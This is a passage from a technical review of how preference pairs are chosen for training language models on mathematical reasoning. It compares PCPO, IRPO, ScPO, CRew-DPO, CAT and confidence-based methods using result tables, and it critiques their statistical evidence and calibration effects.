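Yang and colleagues also adopted ScPO's settings of $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5. The pair of candidate A and its rejected response would have a weight of 0.75. In ScPO, a low weight means the label may be wrong. PCPO's labels come from gold answers, so a low weight means only that the two responses have little text in common.

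| | IRPO | ScPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates chosen from rejected | Gold answer | Vote among samples | Gold answer |
| How the two responses come together | Order of the lists | One with the most common answer, one with the rarest | Each wrong response with its highest-scoring right one |
| Pair weight | None | Lead in the vote | Pair score |
| Considers the text before the final answer | No | No | Yes |

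The fairest comparison for PCPO is with IRPO, which has the same information about which answers are correct. Prasad and colleagues designed ScPO for training without gold answers, so a win over ScPO could come entirely from the labels rather than from token probabilities.

### Results on four models

Yang and colleagues trained on 30,000 problems, a quarter each from GSM8K, MATH, Orca-Math and Cn-K12 (Chinese school mathematics). They ran two rounds of 15,000 training examples each. The models were Llama-3 8B Instruct, Mathstral 7B (a mathematics model from Mistral), and the general and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table gives greedy accuracy before training and after the second round.

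| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3 8B**, before | 71.3 | 30.8 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| IRPO | 81.1 | 30.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| ScPO | 81.6 | 32.2 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| PCPO | 82.8 | 33.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| **Mathstral 7B**, before | 84.3 | 57.2 | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| IRPO | 87.7 | 58.4 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| ScPO | 87.6 | 60.4 | 24.1 | 27.5 |
| PCPO | 89.0 | 61.8 | 25.2 | 32.5 |
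| **Qwen2.5 7B**, before | 92.3 | 76.4 | 38.5 | 47.5 |
| IRPO | 92.3 | 77.6 | 40.1 | 52.5 |
| ScPO | 92.3 | 76.8 | 39.9 | 57.5 |
| PCPO | 92.6 | 78.0 | 40.3 | 57.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math 7B**, before | 92.9 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 62.5 |
| IRPO | 92.7 | 79.8 | 44.6 | 65.0 |
| ScPO | 93.1 | 80.8 | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| PCPO | 93.3 | 81.4 | 44.3 | 67.5 |

PCPO has the best score in 13 of the 16 columns, ties for the best in two and trails in one. With a vote over eight samples, it leads in 14 and ties in two. On Llama-3, it beats IRPO by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH-500, and ScPO by 1.2 and 1.0.

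Part of PCPO's lead on Llama-3 comes from the other methods making the model worse on some benchmarks. After IRPO training, the model scored slightly lower than before on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and it went from solving four AMC23 problems to solving none. PCPO left the AMC23 score unchanged. On GSM8K, all three methods improved the model's score by about ten points, so the choice among them made little difference.

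PCPO does less well in the first round, where it leads in ten of the sixteen comparisons, ties in one and loses five, four of them on the Qwen models. On AMC23, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 47.5% to 45.0% with PCPO and rose to 55.0% with ScPO. Yang and colleagues still write that PCPO "consistently outperforms" the other two methods on the Qwen models across all the test sets. On MATH-500, one round of PCPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math's score to 80.6% and one round of IRPO raised it to 81.2%, although they report that PCPO kept improving the model while IRPO and ScPO fell below the starting score.

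They attribute the small gains on Qwen to the models' earlier training, in which Alibaba had already used repeated fine-tuning and a reward model. This is plausible and fits the small gains that Jang and colleagues found from agreement-based pairs on models that could already follow instructions. On GSM8K, both Qwen models started above 92%, so no method could have improved them much.

### How the gains compare with noise

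PCPO's largest leads in the second round are on AMC23, where each problem is worth 2.5 points, so its five-point leads over ScPO on Llama-3 and Mathstral each amount to two problems. In the text, Yang and colleagues cite a 7.5-point lead over ScPO for Llama-3 on AMC23, but that figure comes from the first round. The lead fell to 5 points in the second.

PCPO's lead of 1.0 point over ScPO on MATH-500 amounts to five problems. With only 500 problems, a single score has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing two models is more precise because they face the same problems, but if their results differed on 60 of the 500, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight problems. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the standard error is about 1 point at these scores, and the lead of 1.2 points amounts to 16 problems.

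Random variation in training adds to this. Yang and colleagues report one score per method and test set, with no error bars or repeated runs. *SRPO* (2026), which studies a different training method, averages over five random seeds and reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 to 0.6 on GSM8K. Small differences in test procedure also affect scores. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math model scored 81.0% on MATH-500 in the PCPO experiments and 79.8% in *BPO* (2025). This 1.2-point gap is twice PCPO's lead over ScPO on the same model.

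PCPO came first in most of the second-round comparisons, which is better evidence for it than any single result. If the three methods were equally good, it would have come first in about a third of the sixteen comparisons, and it did so in far more. But the comparisons are not independent. Each method produced one final model from each starting model, so a lucky training run would raise that model's scores on all four test sets.

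### The same loss for every method

PCPO and IRPO select different pairs and use different losses. To isolate the effect of the pairs, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with plain DPO on the pairs each method selected. These are the scores with greedy decoding after two rounds.

| Pairs and loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO's pairs, DPO | 81.7 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
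| ScPO's pairs, DPO | 81.3 | 31.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| PCPO's pairs, DPO | 81.9 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| PCPO's pairs, PCPO's loss | 82.8 | 33.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

PCPO's pairs are still the best on every test set, but the margins are small. They beat the better of the other two by 0.2 points on GSM8K (about three problems) and 0.2 on MATH-500 (one problem). The largest lead is 1.9 points, on OlympiadBench.

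The first round is the cleaner test of selection because all the methods draw on responses from the same starting model. By the second round, each method draws on a model already trained on its own first-round pairs. After one round, training on PCPO's pairs beat training on IRPO's by 0.8 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MATH-500, 0.6 on OlympiadBench and one problem on AMC23. Comparing PCPO with IRPO is close to comparing it with random pairs that prefer a right answer to a wrong one. PCPO did better on this model, but a second run could erase the margin.

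PCPO's loss adds both an NLL term and a pair weight to DPO's loss. A first-round experiment with the same pairs and an unweighted NLL term makes it possible to separate their effects.

| Loss on PCPO's pairs, round 1 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.6 | 30.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| DPO and NLL term | 80.0 | 30.6 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| DPO and NLL term, weighted by the pair score | 80.1 | 32.2 | 7.9 | 15.0 |

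The NLL term, which Pang and colleagues found crucial on Llama-2, did not help here. The weight raised greedy accuracy on all four sets, but by only 0.1 points on GSM8K. With a vote over eight samples, the weighted loss did worse than the unweighted one on MATH-500 (36.6% against 37.4%) and OlympiadBench (9.5% against 10.7%). Yang and colleagues say their loss learns more efficiently because it raised the probability of the chosen responses more than plain DPO did. But the NLL term is meant to raise that probability, so the comparison is weak evidence about the weight's effect.

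### Other training losses

Yang and colleagues also tried PCPO's pairs with four other losses on Llama-3 8B, for one round each. RPO, the single-round form of IRPO, is DPO with the NLL term. IPO is a DPO variant meant to reduce overfitting, ORPO works without a reference model, and TDPO applies its constraints to individual tokens. Each cell gives greedy accuracy first with the loss's ordinary pairs, then with PCPO's.

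| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.8 → 80.6 | 29.4 → 30.4 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 5.0 → 7.5 |
| RPO | 79.1 → 80.0 | 29.4 → 30.6 | 7.3 → 7.4 | 0.0 → 5.0 |
| IPO | 80.6 → 81.3 | 24.4 → 32.2 | 8.1 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 15.0 |
| ORPO | 81.6 → 81.9 | 27.0 → 29.0 | 8.0 → 8.6 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| TDPO | 79.8 → 79.7 | 29.8 → 30.4 | 7.7 → 8.4 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

Seventeen of the twenty scores rose, two stayed the same and one fell by 0.1. This is the strongest sign that the selection has an effect, because the direction of the change hardly depends on the loss. But the five losses probably reused the same two sets of pairs. If the ordinary set was poor by chance, all five comparisons would be biased toward the selected set, and only drawing new sets could rule that out.

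The largest gain, 7.8 points on MATH-500 with IPO, mostly offsets a drop from 30.8% to 24.4% when IPO was trained on its ordinary pairs. Even with PCPO's pairs, IPO was the only one of the five losses that left the model above its starting score on MATH-500. With the other four, PCPO's pairs only made the score fall less.

Two majority-vote accuracies also differ between tables, though the runs appear to be the same. After one round of DPO on PCPO's pairs, AMC23 accuracy is 10.0% in one table and 15.0% in another. On ordinary pairs, GSM8K accuracy is 88.1% in one and 87.4% in the other. These discrepancies don't affect the greedy scores, but the AMC23 one is as large as several of the gains.

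### What the extra computation buys

One round of IRPO or ScPO took an average of 7.7 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs. A round of PCPO took 8.9 hours.

| Step | IRPO and ScPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Building the pairs | – | 1.2 |
| Training | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 7.7 | 8.9 |

The extra 1.2 hours, about 15% of the total, are spent computing token probabilities and comparing responses. Yang and colleagues consider this worthwhile, though they call the gain marginal. Some of the time looks avoidable, because a token's probability depends only on the response that contains it, so the model needs to process each response only once, however many candidate pairs include it. The model also computes these probabilities when it first writes the response, and a developer could save them then. A developer could instead use the 1.2 hours to sample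 about a third more responses, or roughly 22 per problem rather than 16, but nobody has compared the two uses of the time.

### The missing comparison with edit distance

PCPO uses two measures of similarity, edit distance and the pair score, and the experiments never test edit distance without the pair score. One control would pair each wrong response with the nearest right one by edit distance and keep everything else the same. Another would set every token score to 1, so that the pair score became the share of matched tokens. If either did as well as PCPO, the probabilities would be unnecessary, as would most of the computation needed to build the pairs.

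This is a serious possibility, because the partner PCPO picked was also the nearest one by edit distance in about half of the final pairs. The case study can't settle it, because it reports only the pair scores and not how much of each score came from overlap.

It is also unclear whether similar pairs are the right choice. *Self-Explore* (2024) builds its baseline by pairing each right solution with the wrong one at the greatest edit distance from it, the opposite of PCPO's approach, and *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes the literature as divided over whether to use pairs with strong contrasts or minimal differences. No other group seems to have published a replication of PCPO, so the evidence for it consists of one set of experiments on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

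## Choosing pairs by the model's confidence

PCPO uses token probabilities to compare two responses. Other methods use them to estimate how confident the model is, and choose pairs based on that estimate. A confidence score can rank the right-over-wrong pairs that correctness filtering allows, or it can replace the gold answer altogether. Papers use "confidence" for several quantities, some of which separate right responses from wrong ones much better than others.

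### Four measures of confidence

The most obvious measure is the probability of the whole response. Because that shrinks as responses get longer, researchers usually take the average log-probability per token:

$$m(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Perplexity is $\exp(-m(y))$, so lower perplexity means higher confidence, and both measures rank responses in the same order. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have an average log-probability of −0.34 and a perplexity of 1.41.

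Answer confidence ignores everything except the final answer. If $A$ is the set of positions that the answer occupies, it is

$$c(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If the third token in the example is the whole answer, the answer confidence is 0.8. The reasoning still affects this confidence, because the probability of each answer token depends on all the text before it.

Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It takes into account the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each position. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

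$$\text{SC}(y)=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,\pi(j\mid x,\,y_{<i})\big)$$

This is zero if every token is equally likely at every position, and it grows as the distribution moves away from uniform. The inner sum weights all tokens equally, so the score depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the thousands of tokens that don't fit. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.42, even though the top two tokens are almost tied.

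The fourth quantity describes a pair of responses. It is the gap between their average log-probabilities under the reference model:

$$g=\big|\,m_{\text{ref}}(y_c)-m_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\,\big|$$

The absolute value removes the sign of the gap, so $g$ can help us decide whether to keep a pair but not which response to prefer.

### How well the measures separate right from wrong

Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the second-hardest level of MATH. Right responses had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. Perplexity barely separated right from wrong, and responses that never reached an answer scored better on it. In one example, the model factors a quadratic incorrectly but makes no further errors. The later steps score about as well on perplexity as the matching steps of a correct solution, because they follow just as predictably from what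 came before.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, tested answer confidence on RewardMATH, where the task is to pick the one correct solution from ten. They compared it with perplexity and with two ways of asking the model directly. One asks for a score of up to five points, and the other asks whether the solution is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" or "No". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced all the scores. The second column gives accuracy on MATH-500 when each score is used to choose one of the model's own sixteen responses.

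| Score | RewardMATH | Best of 16 on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.00 | – |
| Perplexity | 2.07 | 55.8 |
| Model as judge, up to five points | 13.25 | 64.0 |
| Probability of "Yes" or "No" | 16.56 | 67.4 |
| Answer confidence | 27.12 | 72.2 |

Perplexity did worse than a random choice on RewardMATH, so some wrong solution was nearly always more predictable to Qwen than the right one. Several models wrote the solutions, and differences in length or style may explain this.

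Preference pairs usually come from the model's own responses, so the MATH-500 column is more relevant. Answer confidence was the best of the four scores there too, but its 72.2% is only a point above Qwen's score with no selection. A majority vote over sixteen responses reached 78.2%, and weighting the votes by answer confidence raised that to 79.2%, a difference of five problems. Kang and colleagues likewise found that picking the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate on MATH than voting. Agreement across samples therefore looks like a better guide than confidence for a developer with no gold answers.

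Answer confidence may also work differently in models that use extended reasoning. Althoubi fitted a predictor of correctness to six signals, including the log-probability of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. The weight was negative for all four reasoning models in the study. Because the predictor also included five other signals, a negative weight doesn't prove that confident answers are more often wrong. But a long chain of thought may determine the answer well before the model writes it, in which case the final probability mostly reflects how strongly the reasoning favored that answer.

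### CRew-DPO

Du and colleagues call their confidence score CRew, and CRew-DPO is the training method they built on it:

1. The model writes 30 responses to each problem.
2. A program forms every pair that correctness filtering allows and computes the gap in answer confidence between the two responses.
3. It keeps the pairs with the largest gaps, ten per problem on MATH and fifteen on GSM8K.
4. Plain DPO trains the model on them, with $\beta$ = 0.3.

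The aim is for right answers to have high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. In the invented pool, r1 over r8 has the largest confidence gap, 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The next four pairs are r2 over r8 (0.40), r1 over r7 (0.30), r1 over r6 (0.25) and r3 over r8 (0.20). If the method kept only these five pairs, r8 would be the rejected response in three of them, and r4, the model's most confident mistake, would be in none.

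The gold answer is essential here because ranking by the same score alone would put r4, which is wrong, highest. The pair with the largest gap would then be r4 over r8, at 0.57.

Choosing the largest gaps means choosing pairs that the model's confidence already ranks correctly. The pair r3 over r4, where the wrong answer has the higher confidence by 0.37, comes last of the fifteen, although it is the pair that most needs correcting. (Du and colleagues don't specify whether the gap has a sign. If they used its absolute size, this pair would come third.)

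Another experiment by Du and colleagues is evidence against favoring confident responses. They had Qwen write several right solutions to each MATH problem, then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3 8B on either the most or the least confident ones. Training on the least confident solutions gave clearly better accuracy on MATH-500, whichever of three models computed the confidence. They suggest that these solutions are more varied. The result may not carry over to DPO, because the experiment used supervised training on another model's text, but CRew-DPO does tend to take its chosen responses from the more confident ones. Du and colleagues did not try pairs with small or reversed gaps.

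### Gains in judging and gains in solving

Training on these pairs made answer confidence a much better signal of which solution was right. The RewardMATH score rose from 27.12 to 36.02 after one round and 38.72 after two, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 without this training (38.51). Du and colleagues also measured how many problems the model could solve. They compared CRew-DPO with plain DPO on random right-over-wrong pairs, ReST-EM (supervised training on right responses), and DPO on pairs that the model itself had scored as a judge. The RewardMATH column is for models trained on MATH.

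| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 90.37 | 27.12 |
| Plain DPO | 73.0 | 92.27 | 29.19 |
| ReST-EM, round 1 | 74.8 | 92.42 | 28.78 |
| ReST-EM, round 2 | 72.4 | 91.81 | 29.81 |
| Model as judge, round 1 | 74.0 | 92.12 | 27.12 |
| Model as judge, round 2 | 72.4 | 92.12 | 27.12 |
| CRew-DPO, round 1 | 75.0 | 92.42 | 36.02 |
| CRew-DPO, round 2 | 71.4 | 92.57 | 38.72 |

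After one round, CRew-DPO led plain DPO by 2.0 points (ten problems) on MATH-500. On GSM8K it led by two problems after the first round and four after the second. ReST-EM, which uses neither confidence nor rejected responses, was one problem behind CRew-DPO on MATH-500 and tied with it on GSM8K. CRew-DPO may also have trained on more data than plain DPO, since it used up to ten or fifteen pairs per problem and plain DPO seems to have used one random pair.

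In the second round on MATH, the model again got better at judging solutions, but its accuracy at solving problems fell almost to its starting level. The other two methods with a second round also lost accuracy on MATH-500, so choosing pairs by confidence may not have caused the drop. Still, the result shows that a model can get better at separating right solutions from wrong ones without solving more problems. CRew-DPO has some advantage on RewardMATH, because the test ranks solutions by answer confidence, which the method also uses to select training pairs.

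Better judging is still useful in itself. Du and colleagues had the original model write sixteen responses, then weighted the votes by confidence. Accuracy was higher with the trained model's confidence than with the original model's, even when training used GSM8K and the test was MATH, or the reverse.

### CAT: pairs with the same correctness

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, use confidence to try to make reasoning models write less on easy problems without losing accuracy on hard ones. Their method, Confidence-Adaptive Thinking, only pairs responses that are both right or both wrong. It prefers the shorter of two right responses and the longer of two wrong ones, on the reasoning that a failed attempt probably needed more work. The invented pool allows three pairs of right responses and ten pairs of wrong ones.

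Each response gets a value $r(y)$ of $1/|y|$ if it is right and $-1/|y|$ if it is wrong, where $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The score of a pair multiplies the difference in this value by the difference in self-certainty:

$$s_{\text{right}}=\Delta r\cdot\Delta\text{SC},\qquad s_{\text{wrong}}=-\Delta r\cdot\Delta\text{SC}$$

Both differences are the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value. Suppose both responses are correct, the chosen one has 500 tokens and a self-certainty of 17.8, and the rejected one has 1,000 tokens and a self-certainty of 17.0. Then $\Delta r$ is 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.001, $\Delta\text{SC}$ is 0.8, and the score is 0.0008. When both responses are wrong, the sign change gives the highest scores to pairs in which a long, uncertain response is chosen over a short, confident one.

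For each problem, the method keeps the highest-scoring pairs of each kind. It then pools the pairs from all problems, drops the lowest-scoring 15%, and keeps at most one pair of each kind per problem. Because the score uses one over the length, doubling the length of both responses in a pair halves its score. The 15% cut therefore probably removes mostly pairs from problems that need long solutions.

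Jiang and colleagues drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 MATH problems. For R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, this produced 1,765 right-right pairs and only 130 wrong-wrong pairs. They trained with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that compares average log-probabilities without a reference model, and changed its loss so that each response's weight also depends on its self-certainty and length. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the mean number of tokens per response.

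| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, before | 82.9 (5,087) | 28.9 (16,609) | 34.0 (10,100) |
| R1-1.5B, CAT | 86.1 (4,087) | 31.1 (12,619) | 37.0 (9,716) |
| R1-7B, before | 91.7 (3,657) | 53.3 (12,831) | 49.2 (8,553) |
| R1-7B, CAT | 93.9 (2,431) | 58.9 (9,880) | 54.0 (7,781) |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 96.2 (5,549) | 74.4 (14,437) | 59.9 (7,241) |
| Qwen3-8B, CAT | 96.6 (3,546) | 76.7 (11,774) | 60.9 (4,819) |

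Responses got shorter and accuracy rose in all nine cases. Much of this improvement comes from pairing by length in general. DAST, an earlier method that pairs responses in a similar way but judges difficulty by how often the model answers correctly, came within 0.6 points of CAT's accuracy on MATH-500 for every model. CAT has a clearer advantage there in response length. On R1-7B, its responses averaged 2,431 tokens, compared with 2,997 for DAST.

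Jiang and colleagues also isolated what self-certainty adds to the choice of pairs, which few studies of selection rules do. In experiments on R1-7B, they removed it from the pair score, from the loss, and from both.

| Self-certainty used in | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair score and loss | 93.9 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Loss only | 93.0 | 56.7 | 50.5 |
| Pair score only | 93.2 | 53.3 | 51.0 |
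| Neither | 92.6 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

Adding self-certainty to the pair score raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on MATH-500, 2.2 to 3.3 on AIME and 1.5 to 3.5 on GPQA. The AIME figures average three runs over 30 problems, so a gain of 3.3 points is three more correct attempts out of 90. The consistent improvement is better evidence than any single gain. But it only supports using self-certainty to choose which short solutions to prefer, and CAT still needs gold answers to identify correct responses.

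### Keeping pairs with a large gap in reference probability

*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fourth quantity to filter a dataset of already labeled pairs, keeping only those whose gap $g$ reaches a threshold. A gap of 1 means the typical token in one response is about 2.7 times as likely as in the other.

Diwan and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 pairs of replies to general prompts, with quality scores from GPT-4. Pairs with a larger gap in reference probability also tended to have a larger difference in GPT-4's scores, regardless of which reply the reference model gave the higher probability. The researchers trained three models with DPO on the full set and on filtered versions, then tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's replies out of ten. The brackets show how much of the data remained after filtering.

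| Model | All pairs | Gap of at least 1 | Gap of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 6.97 (48%) | 6.99 (21%) |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.40 | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.74 | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

Mistral scored highest, at 7.13, with a threshold of 0.5, which kept 70% of the pairs. Gains were larger on coding, mathematics and reasoning questions, ranging from about 0.4 points for Mistral and Llama 3.1 to nearly 1.0 for Llama-3.

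The experiment lacks a comparison with random subsets of the same size. Training on half the pairs also means fewer updates, which alone could help if the full set trains the model for too long. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and no single threshold was best for all three models.

It is also unclear whether the rule would work on pairs of a model's own solutions. UltraFeedback's replies come from many sources, so their probabilities vary widely. Two solutions sampled from the same model might have typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, a log-probability gap of 0.18, which is too small to pass any threshold that Diwan and colleagues tried. *TUR-DPO* (2026) does the opposite on GSM8K and MATH. It pairs the response that a judge ranks highest with the rejected response closest to it in reference log-probability, on the theory that near-ties give a stronger training signal. Neither paper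 tests its rule against the other's.

### Ranking by confidence without gold answers

Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF) ranks responses by the model's confidence alone, without a gold answer. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) produce ten responses per problem by starting each with a different one of the ten most probable first tokens and continuing greedily. They find the final answer in each response and score it by the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens at each position, averaged over the answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. Unlike self-certainty, this measure drops when the two most probable tokens are almost tied.

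Higher-scoring responses become the chosen ones and lower-scoring responses the rejected ones. One version of RLSF trains on these pairs with DPO. The other uses them to train a reward model, then applies PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table gives accuracy for each, followed by calibration error, both in percent. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better. MultiArith contains simple arithmetic word problems, and the last two sets are multiple choice.

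| Test set and model | Before | DPO version | PPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.44 / 20.75 | 71.62 / 25.12 | 78.06 / 18.35 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.67 / 42.86 | 50.73 / 38.15 | 58.62 / 41.92 |
| MultiArith, Gemma 2 2B | 98.12 / 7.43 | 96.13 / 10.52 | 98.83 / 7.81 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 85.57 / 12.24 | 84.74 / 17.43 | 88.14 / 12.54 |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B | 96.96 / 16.12 | 97.05 / 18.83 | 97.04 / 5.12 |
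| CommonsenseQA, Phi-2 | 54.46 / 25.12 | 59.79 / 30.91 | 61.13 / 19.64 |

The DPO version lowered accuracy in all four mathematics comparisons and made calibration worse in five of the six rows. The PPO version raised accuracy in five rows and improved calibration in four. Both versions used the same kind of ranking, so the ranking contains some useful information, but training on it directly as preference pairs worked badly for mathematics. This may be because a reward model learns what confident responses have in common, which makes individual mistakes in the ranking matter less, while DPO trains on each mistaken pair.

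After PPO, the models score roughly as well on GSM8K as the original models do when they write ten responses and give the most confident answer (58.52% for Qwen and 89.18% for Gemma). Training therefore seems to have taught the models to give in one response the kind of answer they would previously have selected from ten. The Qwen results are hard to interpret because the model's starting score of 53.67% is very low for one distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Jiang and colleagues measured 91.7% on the harder MATH-500 for what appears to be the same model. The prompts contained only the question, with no instructions on format, so some of the gain could come from the model's answers becoming easier to extract.

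Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce confident errors and that repeated rounds could push a model further toward its own biases.

### Whether training raises confidence without raising accuracy

One objection to all these methods is that rewarding confidence may simply make the model more confident. To test this, researchers need to measure the level of confidence separately from how it ranks the responses. In the invented pool, mean answer confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.375, so the model is badly overconfident. The right response has the higher confidence in eight of the fifteen possible pairings of a right response with a wrong one, or 53%. This share is the AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

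For choosing pairs, the order of the responses by confidence matters more than the confidence values. If every value rises but the order stays the same, a rule that takes the responses with the highest and lowest confidence picks the same pair. If the order gets worse, the next round of training uses worse pairs.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". These are the results on GSM8K.

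| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.49% | 0.069 | 0.773 |
| Supervised | 94.62% | 0.030 | 0.897 |
| GRPO | 94.16% | 0.052 | 0.799 |
| DPO | 93.78% | 0.047 | 0.629 |

DPO raised accuracy and reduced calibration error here, so the simple form of the objection fails. But it also made confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Over all seven tasks the drop was smaller, from 0.806 to 0.785. Xie and colleagues argue that DPO encourages overconfidence because it rewards only the margin between two responses, while supervised training matches probabilities to frequencies in the data. They did not choose their pairs by confidence, so the concern applies to DPO in general. Their result suggests that confidence scores should be rechecked after each round.

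*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through five rounds of supervised training on its own answers to trivia questions. On a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy barely changed (57.3% to 56.7%), as did AUROC (0.711 to 0.704). Confidence rose by about 5 percentage points relative to accuracy, as the objection predicts. Among the most confident fifth of answers, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A rule without gold answers takes its chosen responses from this group, so a small change in AUROC can hide a larger drop in the accuracy of those responses.

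In a single run, training only on the more confident half of the answers made the overconfidence worse. Most of the increase in overconfidence in the main experiment came from training on each answer twice. With one pass over answers sampled from the model's full distribution, the model's uncertainty about the text it generated stayed flat for five rounds. Sumit and colleagues could correct most of the overconfidence afterwards, without labels, by rescaling the model's probabilities, but this cannot generally repair a worse ranking.

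Using gold answers does not automatically prevent overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on right answers inherently produces it, because the objective keeps rewarding the model for putting more probability on whatever earns the reward. Training can improve calibration if confidence is part of the target. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence, using reinforcement learning that encouraged confident right answers and discouraged confident wrong ones. The model's calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

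## How different the chosen and rejected responses should be

CRew-DPO selects the two responses with the widest gap in confidence, and PCPO selects two responses with nearly the same text. These rules are compatible because the quality gap between two responses is separate from their text distance. The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is, which researchers usually measure with a reward model or a judge. The text distance is how much of the wording differs. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, which creates a wide quality gap with almost no text distance. Two correct solutions that use different methods have no quality gap, even if they share little text.

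In real data, a wide quality gap between two responses doesn't imply a large distance between them. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured distance in UltraFeedback using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and found that pairs with a wider gap in their ratings tended to be closer together. They considered this counterintuitive and suspect a weakness in the embedding model.

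### Where to place the two responses on the quality scale

A common recipe draws five responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead drew 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. They computed the mean score μ and standard deviation σ for each prompt, assuming the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then picked seven responses: the worst, the best, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ.

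Seven responses allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response has the higher score. Xiao and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing and used DPO to train four models on each dataset, for a total of 84 runs. They used Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in an instruction-tuned version and a base version that they had first fine-tuned on conversations. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's replies to 805 general requests with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long replies.

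Pairing a chosen response from μ + 2σ with a rejected one from μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It raised Llama-3 8B Instruct from 23.75% to 48.18%. Taking the rejected response from μ + σ instead, which narrowed the gap, raised it to only 34.63%. No pairing made a model worse.

Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3 8B Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the length-controlled win rate.

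| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

The recommended rejected response is the one two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), but responses between that point and the mean worked nearly as well. Avoiding the very worst response seems to matter more than choosing an exact point.

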